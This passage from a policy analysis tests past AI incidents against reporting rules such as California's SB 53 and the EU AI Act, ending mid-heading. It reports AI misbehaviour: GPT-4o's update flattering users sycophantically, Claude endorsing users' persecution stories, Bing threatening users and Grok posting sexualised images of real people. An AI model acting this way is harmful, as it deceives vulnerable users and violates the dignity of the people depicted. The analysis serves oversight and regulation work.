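- Offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally went well. None of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on direct harm by malicious users.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy.

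OpenAI chose the numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, complaints and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI reduced much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

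OpenAI published two explanations that week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and acknowledged that sycophantic conversations can "cause distress", but did not mention the testers' doubts. OpenAI disclosed those doubts on 2 May in the second, longer account.

### The GPT-4o update at three moments

Before the April 2025 release, OpenAI had nothing that any rule in the panel would treat as an incident. A tester's feeling that a model is slightly off is not a loss of control or a malfunction that has led to harm, and nobody at the company had yet identified the problem as sycophancy. California's SB 53 has a separate duty that applies before release, which requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise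 its assessments of catastrophic risk, but the statute does not require it to cover the model's personality.

By the day of the rollback, OpenAI knew that the update had failed and had reached a very large audience, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. At that scale, SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is equivalent to one user in ten million. The catastrophe clause would still not apply, because the model had done none of the things the clause lists. The loss-of-control clause is slightly more plausible, since OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy. But OpenAI withdrew the model within about a day, and nobody had linked it to a bodily injury. OpenAI has not published how many operations it used to train GPT-4o, but if it used fewer than 10^26, SB 53 would not have covered the model.

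The EU's Code covers mental harm, so whether these incidents would have been reportable is less clear-cut there. The Commission's draft guidance was written for high-risk systems, but it suggests how severe the harm must be. It counts a psychological disease as serious if it keeps a person from significant activities, including day-to-day functioning, which is well beyond distress after a strange conversation.

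The verdict on 28 April is therefore "below severity" under both laws, and the event was a near miss. The Code calls for data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident to which they may be connected. One confirmed case could have changed the European verdict. If OpenAI had known that a user had been hospitalised after the model encouraged her to stop taking her medication, it would have had 15 days to report the case. SB 53 would still have required someone to show that the case involved both a loss of control and a bodily injury.

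Months later, lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths and psychological harm. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, prompted by a New York Times article about users who had spiralled after consulting a chatbot, treated the April update as part of a problem that might need more oversight. Severity was no longer the main obstacle to reporting, because the alleged harm included deaths.

The difficulty was now causation, because the test in the draft guidance is whether the harm would have happened in the same form without the malfunction. The April version was in full use for only a few days, and most of the alleged harm followed much longer use of ChatGPT, so lawyers would have to separate the effect of one update from that of GPT-4o in general. The Code requires only reasonable suspicion. It also requires companies to review media reports and social media posts, so a company could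 not easily claim ignorance. But a company that denies responsibility in court has a strong reason not to tell a regulator that it suspects its model.

The late verdict is "arguable" under both the Code and SB 53, though under SB 53 it depends on a stretched reading of "loss of control". The reading is stretched because a model that was rewarded for flattery in training is doing roughly what it learned to do when it flatters users. Under the broader American texts, OpenAI's pre-release review could count as a failure of administrative controls, but its link to a critical harm would be weak.

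### Product faults or early warnings?

One view is that such failures are ordinary product faults that publicity corrects faster than any regulator could. The GPT-4o timeline supports this. If the Code had required a report within 15 days of Sunday 27 April, it would have been due on 12 May. By then OpenAI had restored the old version and published a detailed explanation. The programmer Simon Willison found the company's first account "relatively thin". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared the longer account, which has the same title, to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". Moffatt also got a refund without help from an AI regulator.

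The opposing view is that a harmless failure can reveal a weakness that later causes harm. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, called Bing's behaviour "a warning shot" in Time. He worried less about what the chatbot could do in 2023 than about future systems that would fail in the same poorly understood ways but with more ability to act.

Bing's history also shows that companies can miss warnings from users. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed to a complaint that a user in India posted on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022, more than two months before the launch. It described the same rude and argumentative behaviour. According to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, a Microsoft manager said that earlier tests had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged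 that his team had apparently missed some cases. A duty to report to a government alone would not have fixed this, because the people who would have filed the report had not seen the complaint. A duty to track incidents, like the one in the Code, would have been more useful.

Publicity works best for failures that look bad in a screenshot, such as threats or praise for Hitler. Users are less likely to publicise flattery because they may enjoy it. The users in OpenAI's trial liked the new version, and the full release drew complaints partly because the flattery was so crude. A milder version might have stayed in use for months. Publicity also lets a company decide how much to explain, and xAI's public apology in July 2025 did not prevent later trouble with sexualised images.

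Bing and GPT-4o look like failures that a reporting system should collect, and Air Canada does not. Grok is in between because the immediate cause was an ordinary coding mistake, but the failure also showed how few checks stood between a chatbot's instructions and a public feed. Other developers could use the finding from the GPT-4o case that users' ratings can undo a safeguard in training and that standard tests can miss the problem. OpenAI published this voluntarily, as no rule in the panel would have required it to at the time.

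### Could a rollback trigger a report?

A rule could require developers to report whenever they withdraw a released version of a model, or restore an earlier one, because of how the model behaved. This trigger would not depend on harm, so nobody would have to measure distress or prove causation, and a developer always knows when it has rolled a model back.

The GPT-4o update would have been reportable on 28 April. If the form had required the company to disclose what it knew before release, the regulator would also have learned of the testers' doubts. Grok's failure would have been reportable if the rule had covered instructions and code as well as the model, since xAI removed the code that had caused the problem. Bing's failure would not have been reportable, because Microsoft limited conversations but kept the model.

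A rule requiring a report for each reversed update might produce a manageable number of reports. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so reversing all of them would have produced only five reports. Smaller changes are far more common, and software companies often reverse them because of crashes or slow responses. The rule would need to exclude those reversals, and probably changes that reached few users.

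Companies could also easily avoid this threshold. OpenAI's change to the system prompt on Sunday night had already reduced much of the problem before the rollback began. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could stop after a change like that, or release a corrected version under a new name instead of restoring the old one. It could also run a long trial of a doubtful update with a small share of its users, then end the trial without announcing it.

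Worse, the rule might discourage rollbacks. Restoring a version known to work is often the quickest way to protect users. If rollbacks were the only remedy that led to a report, companies would have a reason to try slower or weaker remedies first.

A better trigger would be any urgent change a developer makes to a released model to protect people from its behaviour. Changing the prompt, limiting conversations and restoring an old version would all count, so the rule would cover the Bing, Grok and GPT-4o cases. EU law already takes a similar approach to medical devices, whose makers must report certain corrective actions as well as serious incidents.

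Lawyers would still argue about what "urgent" means. Careful companies would correct more faults than careless ones and file more reports, so a regulator shouldn't treat a high count as a sign of a bad company. The trigger also depends on the company deciding to act, so if OpenAI had left the April version in place because users approved of it, there would have been nothing to report.

### Verdicts

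| Rule | Bing's threats | Air Canada's refund advice | Grok's antisemitic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (New York and Illinois nearly identical) | Below severity: no injury. Outside scope if the model was too small | Outside scope: not a frontier developer | Below severity: no known injury |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Below severity: no serious harm to health | Outside scope: not a provider of a large model | Arguable: infringement of fundamental-rights obligations |
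| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Outside scope: not a high-risk system | Outside scope: not a high-risk system | Outside scope: not a high-risk system |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) and RAISE Act of June 2025 (repealed) | Below severity: no link to a critical harm | Outside scope: not a developer of a large model | Below severity: no link to a critical harm |
| OECD definitions (no duty) | Hazard | Incident, if the chatbot was an AI system | Incident |

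| Rule | GPT-4o before release | GPT-4o on the day of the rollback | GPT-4o months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (New York and Illinois nearly identical) | Outside scope: no listed event | Below severity: no known injury | Arguable: "loss of control" and causation |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Outside scope: no incident yet | Below severity: no known serious harm to health | Arguable: whether OpenAI had reason to suspect its model |
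| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Outside scope: not a high-risk system | Outside scope: not a high-risk system | Outside scope: not a high-risk system |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) and RAISE Act of June 2025 (repealed) | Outside scope: no listed event | Below severity: no link to a critical harm | Below severity: link to a critical harm too weak |
| OECD definitions (no duty) | Hazard at most | Hazard, or an incident if distress counts as harm to health | Incident, if the update contributed to any of the alleged harm |

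## Would slow-building and widespread harms have been reported?

Some AI harms build up over months of conversation, and others consist of one small wrong repeated across millions of people. Neither kind has an obvious day on which a company should file a report, which is a problem for rules that set deadlines by counting days from an incident.

### Why reporting rules need an event

Under most reporting rules, an event's date starts the deadline, its location determines which authority receives the report, and its victims determine how severe it was. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for a harm that continues at a low level across many people, with no clear start, end or single event, such as psychological harm from chatbots or the slow spread of manipulation. They stress that a standing condition differs from a hazard because the harm is already happening.

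A rule written for events works badly for an ongoing condition. If the condition counts as an incident, it triggers the rule every day, and the regulator soon learns nothing new from the reports. If it doesn't count, the regulator never hears about it.

The rules differ in how well their wording covers slow-building and widespread harms. SB 53's catastrophe clause requires "a single incident". The EU's Article 3(49) refers to "an incident or malfunctioning", but the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* describes the duty for high-risk systems as an early warning system for "potentially harmful patterns". The OECD's non-binding definition fits these harms best because it includes a "circumstance" and a "series of events".

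Companies may also fail to notice harm spread thinly across many users. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in the service itself, which a company is well placed to detect, whereas damage to a user's health or family life mostly happens where the company has no monitors.

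### Deaths after long chatbot use

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Both families allege that the chatbots contributed to the deaths. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death.

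A single death is severe enough for any rule that counts individual victims, so whether these cases would have been reported depends on other parts of the threshold. The Setzer case falls outside scope because Character.AI is not known to have trained a model above the American or European minimum. OpenAI is a covered company, so whether its case would have been reported depends on causation and on what the company knew.

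The EU's rules cover indirect links between an AI system and a harm, so a user's own decision does not necessarily rule out a link between a chatbot and a death. The draft guidance applies this standard to high-risk systems, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) suggests that providers of general-purpose models may use the guidance as a reference.

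The harder test to apply is whether Adam Raine would have died without ChatGPT. OpenAI has argued in court that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and any one of those replies would look harmless or even good on its own. His parents' case rests on the whole chat history, so a regulator would have to read seven months of messages even to look for a cause.

Before the lawsuit, OpenAI and the family each had only part of the evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of the boy's messages for self-harm, but a company's logs do not show that a user has died. His parents knew of the death and found the messages afterwards. If OpenAI first learned of the death from the lawsuit on 26 August, the Code of Practice's 10-day limit for deaths would have made its report due on 5 September, almost five months after the boy died.

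The verdict under the Code is "arguable" because OpenAI could deny having reason to suspect its model, though a complaint that quotes the conversations makes that denial difficult. SB 53 fits less well because it would require someone to show that OpenAI had lost control of the model, the same stretched reading that the GPT-4o update needed.

None of the rules in the panel would have required a report on the school shooting that Gomez and colleagues discarded, incident 1375 in the AI Incident Database. The rules cover what an AI system did, and the chatbot did not cause this shooting. OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged this user's violent conversations too, but those conversations were only a missed warning.

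Lowering the harm threshold would not change this. A law that covered the case would need a separate duty to warn about dangerous users, closer to the one some places impose on therapists. A drawback is that companies would be passing private conversations to the police based on software that often makes mistakes.

### Distress across a whole user base

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress:

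| Signs in conversations | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so 0.07% is roughly 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The categories overlap, so adding these figures would overstate the total.

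Later accounts have mixed up these figures. Gomez and colleagues write that 0.07% of users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation", but that percentage covers only psychosis and mania. The separate estimate for suicidal planning is more than twice as high, so their figure leaves out most of the people at risk of suicide.

Even the original figures are hard to compare with each other. For suicide, the user estimate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message estimate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

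Rare conditions are also difficult to measure. Suppose 700 out of a million users are in crisis. A detector that finds 90% of them, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everybody else, would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The measured rate would be 0.16%, when the true rate was 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that small differences in method can change its numbers significantly. The clinicians who judged its models' replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

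The estimates describe the users' condition, not ChatGPT's effect on them. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and some of them may have found the chatbot helpful. But OpenAI also said that its models sometimes gave replies that didn't meet its own standards. With more than a million people at risk each week, those replies probably made at least one person worse.

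The estimates fall outside SB 53 because they describe no event on its list. Whether they were reportable under Article 55 and the Code is arguable. A lawyer could say that a company with these numbers has good reason to suspect that its model has seriously harmed somebody's mental health. OpenAI could answer that the law requires an incident and that a percentage doesn't count as an incident. OpenAI's answer seems closer to the text, which was plainly written for identifiable cases.

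Anthropic studied a related problem in its own chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe type, potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, Claude endorsed users' elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED".

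The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They found some people who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, though, and others who regretted sending messages it had written. None of this clearly amounts to serious harm to health, so the verdict is "below severity".

The prevalence of moderate or severe potential also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate dataset of conversations on which users had chosen to submit feedback. The rise was steepest after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released new models, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any version. It may have occurred because different people began to send feedback. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average, so a company that waits for complaints will miss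 them.

### Three million images

In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. xAI restricted the feature on 8 January and again on 14 January.

The most quoted figure, 6,700 images an hour, is an average over a single day, although Gomez and colleagues call it the peak. It comes from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, who counted the sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images that Grok posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The other five leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

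The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated a higher rate over a longer period. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. Scaled up, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the average at 190 a minute, or 11,400 an hour.

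The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so even if the software sorted every image correctly, sampling error means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The New York Times (2026) counted more conservatively and included only images of women, for a total of 1.8 million. Whether a legal threshold of two million images would have been met therefore depends on whose definition of a sexualised image the law used.

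Under SB 53 the verdict is "outside scope", whether the images are counted separately or together. The law counts deaths, injuries and damage to property, and no one has shown that the three million violations of dignity involved any of these. Grok was also doing what its users asked and what xAI allowed, so it is hard to argue that xAI had lost control of it.

The result is different under the EU's rule. Altering a photograph of an identifiable person involves processing personal data, so the fundamental-rights clause could apply. Coverage of one image is only "arguable", for the same reason as in a single case of biased hiring. Thousands of images an hour would meet any sensible version of the draft guidance's large-scale test within a day.

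Article 55 and the Code therefore cover the flood as a whole, assuming the model that produced the images was large enough to fall under them. A Commission spokesman publicly called Grok's sexual content illegal on 5 January, so xAI knew of the problem by then at the latest, and its report would have been due by 20 January. The second restriction was already in place by that date. When a harm grows this fast, a report filed at the 15-day deadline documents what happened but comes too late to serve as a warning.

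Victims had tried to warn X earlier. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she found altered pictures of herself on New Year's Day and reported them, but received no response. Each such complaint concerns one person and one or two images, so a company learns that the problem is widespread only if someone there counts the complaints.

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has specifically banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick, the ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. The ban creates no new duty to report, but if a similar flood of images happened now, it would be easier to identify which obligation the company had infringed.

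Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of the ones it has. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks, an approach designed for ongoing conditions rather than single events. The Commission is investigating X under that law.

### Automated decisions over many years

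The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. For part of the time, it used a self-learning model to decide which applications to check, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Under the AI Act, a system that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits is high-risk, so Article 73 would apply. The tax authority ran the system for its own use and would count as the provider. Officials' decisions and harsh repayment rules also caused much of the harm, but an indirect link to the model is enough to require a report. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists the draft guidance's examples of reportable infringements, including a very similar case in which a credit-scoring system excludes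 people because of their name or neighbourhood.

The case would therefore have been reportable, but it is unclear when, because the draft guidance does not say how many people count as a large scale. In 2017 the Dutch ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families, and lawyers could have argued about whether that was enough. By 2020, when the data-protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was discriminatory, the scale was clearly large enough.

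The tax authority's belief that the accused parents were guilty would also have delayed a report, because the deadline starts only when the provider sees a likely link between its system and the harm. Officials would have thought the system was working and seen each successful appeal as an isolated mistake, which the draft guidance tells them not to report.

In any case, such reports will not come in Europe for a long time. According to Orrick, AI systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the Act, after which the general exemption for older systems no longer covers them.

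Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage with much simpler software. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used annual tax records to estimate welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings. Someone who earned 13,000 dollars in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned 500 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights, and so to have claimed benefits dishonestly while out of work. The scheme unlawfully raised about 1.7 billion Australian dollars in debts against more than 400,000 people.

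Robodebt easily passes a test of scale, and its flaw affected people from the first day. But the AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and dividing an annual salary by 26 to get a fortnightly figure involves no inference. Robodebt was therefore probably not an AI system, and the verdict is "outside scope". The distinction makes no difference to someone who receives a false debt notice, but AI regulation needs a limit, and unlawful calculations of this kind are a matter for ordinary administrative law.

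### What counts as one incident?

The unit of counting can decide a verdict by itself. Suppose that a chatbot contributes to 120 serious injuries in a year, ten each month and each to a different user. During the year the company releases six versions, and each is in use for two months. A rule that requires more than 50 injuries gives these results:

| Unit | Injuries in one unit | Over 50? |
|---|---|---|
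| One conversation | 1 at most, and often none that anyone can trace to it | No |
| One user | 1 | No |
| One month | 10 | No |
| One model version | 20 | No |
| The whole year | 120 | Yes |

SB 53 would still not require a report, because its catastrophe clause also requires certain conduct by the model. But a rule with the same numerical threshold and no conduct test would lead to opposite results for the same injuries.

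No single unit of counting suits every case, and counting by conversation works badly for nearly all of them. Counting by user fits the Raine case best, because one death is enough to meet the reporting threshold in Europe and the evidence is spread over months of messages. Counting by user would be useless for Grok, because most of the victims were harmed by only one or a few images each.

Counting harms by model version works well when a particular change causes the harm, as with the GPT-4o update. It also helps engineers know where to look. But every new release resets the count to zero, so a company that updates its chatbot often would seldom reach the threshold. People who use a chatbot for a year may also talk to several versions, and nobody could say which one harmed them.

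Counting harms by month requires no theory about their cause and allows one month to be compared with the next. Monthly counts would have shown the surge in harms from Grok immediately, but they would have divided the Dutch scandal into more than a hundred counts, many of them unremarkable.

The available data also limits the choice. OpenAI counted both users and messages. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, so they could not tell whether a thousand worrying conversations came from a thousand people or from fifty. A law that counted harm by user would require companies to link each person's conversations, which would reduce users' privacy.

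### Reporting a change in the rate

Gomez and colleagues propose "tolerance-based monitoring" for standing conditions. A company would measure a harm continuously and report it only when its rate rose abnormally. Banks already treat fraud this way. They expect some losses every month and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, has a chatbot with 20 million weekly users. Each week, Larkfield checks a random sample of one million users for conversations in which the chatbot endorsed a delusion. It normally finds about 200 such conversations, and chance alone would move that number by about 14 in a typical week. Under two tolerances set by the regulator, Larkfield must report if it finds more than 260 in any one week or more than 220 in each of four consecutive weeks.

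After an update, the weekly counts are 224, 231, 228 and 240. No week reaches 260, but the fourth completes the run, so Larkfield has to report. Across all its users, the latest count corresponds to about 4,800 people a week instead of 4,000. Larkfield has to report even if nobody has found a victim, proved that the chatbot caused an illness, or decided when the incident began.

This approach would have worked well for Grok. There had been no comparable flood before late December, so this one would have exceeded any reasonable tolerance within a day or so. The approach might also have led Anthropic to file a report in 2025, when the rate of disempowerment potential seemed to rise. Anthropic would have had to say that the cause was unknown and that the rise might not be real, but a regulator could still have asked whether other companies saw the same thing.

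A threshold based on a change in rate would not have helped in the Raine case, because one death does not change a rate. It is also weak at detecting harms that a system causes from its first day, such as discrimination by nationality, because they become part of the baseline. Robodebt increased reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week, but the government wanted that increase and thought it was recovering public money.

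The method can also miss slow growth, which is a serious problem because it is meant to catch slow-building harm. Suppose Larkfield recalculates its baseline from the previous 12 weeks and its rate rises by 1% a week. Each new count is less than 7% above the baseline, which is within both tolerances, so Larkfield never reports, even though its rate is 68% higher after a year. With a fixed baseline of 200, the count would pass 220 in the tenth week and Larkfield would have to report in the thirteenth. But a fixed baseline goes out of date, so a regulator would probably also want an absolute ceiling that no company could exceed, whatever its history.

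Nobody could run such a system across the industry today because companies have not agreed on what to measure. OpenAI's "possible signs of mental health emergencies" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap, but measurements of one cannot be converted into measurements of the other. Gomez and colleagues would therefore standardise the categories first, then require continuous measurement, and then set tolerances.

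There is also no baseline, because OpenAI and Anthropic published studies of particular periods rather than a regular series. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A better detector can lower the measured rate even if the product is no safer. In the earlier example, halving the false alarms would reduce the rate by almost a third without any change in the users.

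Finally, the companies hold the data. Outsiders could measure Grok's images because Grok posted them publicly. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January, which provided a useful check on xAI's new safeguards. The same researchers found that Grok's own app and website could still produce far more explicit images. For private conversations, a regulator would depend on the company's own detector, and a company that looked less carefully would report less harm. Auditors with access to the detector and a sample of its results could reduce this problem, though they would have to read some very private messages.

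Regular reporting exists in nearby areas of law. X has begun sending quarterly reports to Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, on how it handles users' complaints about suspected hate and terror content. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, as signed in 2025, will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Neither sets a tolerance, but a few years of such counts would provide a record of what is normal, which tolerance-based monitoring lacks.

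### Verdicts

| Rule | Setzer (Character.AI) | Raine (ChatGPT) | School shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (New York and Illinois nearly identical) | Outside scope: not known to be a frontier developer | Arguable: "loss of control" and causation | Below severity: the chatbot was not a cause |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Outside scope: not known to provide a large enough model | Arguable: whether OpenAI had reason to suspect its model | Below severity: the chatbot was not a cause |
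| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Outside scope: not a high-risk system | Outside scope: not a high-risk system | Outside scope: not a high-risk system |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) and RAISE Act of June 2025 (repealed) | Outside scope: not known to have a large enough model | Below severity: no link to a critical harm | Below severity: the chatbot was not a cause |
| OECD definitions (no duty) | Incident, if the chatbot contributed | Incident, if the chatbot contributed | Not an incident |

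| Rule | Distress among ChatGPT's users | Grok's sexualised images | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (New York and Illinois nearly identical) | Outside scope: no listed event | Outside scope: no listed event | Outside scope: not a frontier developer | Outside scope: not a frontier developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Arguable: whether a rate can be an "incident" | Caught: infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. Arguable for one image | Outside scope: not a general-purpose model | Outside scope: not a general-purpose model |
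| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Outside scope: not a high-risk system | Outside scope: not a high-risk system | Caught: infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. Arguable in the early years | Outside scope: probably not an AI system |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) and RAISE Act of June 2025 (repealed) | Below severity: no link to a critical harm | Below severity: no link to a critical harm | Outside scope: not a large model | Outside scope: not a large model |
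| OECD definitions (no duty) | Incident, if ChatGPT contributed to any of the distress | Incident | Incident | Probably not an AI incident |

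## Would data leaks and thefts of models have been reported?

A data leak usually has a date, a cause and victims a company can count, unlike the harms in the previous section. Governments required companies to report leaks long before they passed any AI law, and those older rules cover several well-known leaks at AI companies that SB 53 does not. They are less useful for model theft because most of them protect personal data.

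### The older duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify a data-protection authority. The rule has no minimum number of victims and doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm. A company is exempt only if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected.

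The United States has no comprehensive federal equivalent. But all 50 states require companies to tell people about breaches that expose certain types of personal information, and sometimes to tell regulators too, as Merken and Scarcella explain. California's list of covered information includes Social Security numbers, medical information, card numbers together with any code needed to use them, and email addresses together with passwords. Conversations with a chatbot, however private, are not covered unless they contain an item on the list.

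Under a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, public companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They may not unreasonably delay that decision. The rule can cover the theft of a trade secret even if no customer is affected.

### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

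On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat histories. They posted about it online, and OpenAI took the service offline.

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the problem to open-source software that connected ChatGPT's servers to a temporary store of user data. The servers shared a pool of connections, and each connection returned answers in the order it received requests. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the queue and went to the next user of that connection. This usually caused an error, but when the data matched the type requested, the server displayed one user's data to another. A change OpenAI made at 1 a.m. Pacific time caused a surge in cancelled requests.

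The bug may also have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The information included names, email addresses, payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of cards. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached a stranger.

No AI rule in the panel would have required a report. SB 53 lists no event like this one, and the EU's Code of Practice covers harm that a model helped to cause, but this fault was in software that any website might use. California might not have required a report even if the consequences had been more serious. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would fall below SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and a billion dollars.

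The GDPR did apply, and OpenAI says it notified Ireland's data-protection authority on 23 March, within the 72-hour deadline. It gave the number of people potentially affected in each EU country and assumed that the Irish authority would share the information. But a company can deal with a single lead authority only if it has an establishment in the EU, and OpenAI had none until it set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March.

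Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened its investigation after reading press reports. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records that 440 of the people potentially affected were Italian and that the authority had received no notification from OpenAI. The Garante also treated OpenAI's emails to users as an admission that the risk was high, because the GDPR requires such messages only when it is. OpenAI replied that it had sent them voluntarily. The Garante's reasoning could discourage other companies from telling users more than the law requires.

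The Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros. According to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), only 320,000 euros of this was for failing to report the breach. The rest was for processing personal data unlawfully and for not carrying out measures the Garante had ordered in 2023.

In March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision. It held that the Italian case should have moved to Ireland in February 2024, when Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as the company's EU establishment, nine months before the Garante issued the fine. The court ruled only on the first of OpenAI's ten objections, so it did not decide whether OpenAI should have notified Italy about the bug.

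In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the remaining questions. PPC Land is less confident in *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). It notes that the ruling does not address whether or when Ireland will act, and cites official data showing that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine.

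The GDPR's reporting threshold still captured the leak. OpenAI filed a report within the deadline, and the dispute was over whether it had told the right authority. American breach laws probably did not apply, because the bug exposed no full card numbers and OpenAI was not a public company.

A similar bug might not be reportable in future. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a European Commission proposal to extend the reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and focus on higher-risk breaches. OpenAI said its own incident was not high-risk. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that three-way negotiations come next, so the 72-hour rule still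 applies.

### The break-in that OpenAI kept private

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board that April. The public learned of the break-in only in July 2024, from The New York Times.

According to the newspaper, the executives kept the break-in private because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, later sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

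The older laws would probably not have captured this theft. State breach laws applied only to thefts of listed types of personal information. Employees' names and messages are personal data under the GDPR, but OpenAI could have argued that the theft posed little risk to the employees. The SEC's rule did not exist until later that year, and it would not have covered a private company. Even at a public company, executives who saw no need to call the FBI might have decided that the theft was not material.

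SB 53 would not have required a report either. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models, so the law's clause on model weights would not apply. Under the EU's Code, the case is "arguable", because a company could dispute whether stealing design details without taking a model is a "serious cybersecurity breach".

A report would have let the government assess for itself who the hacker was. OpenAI may have been right that the hacker acted alone, but an intelligence agency would have been better able to check.

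### Two databases without a lock

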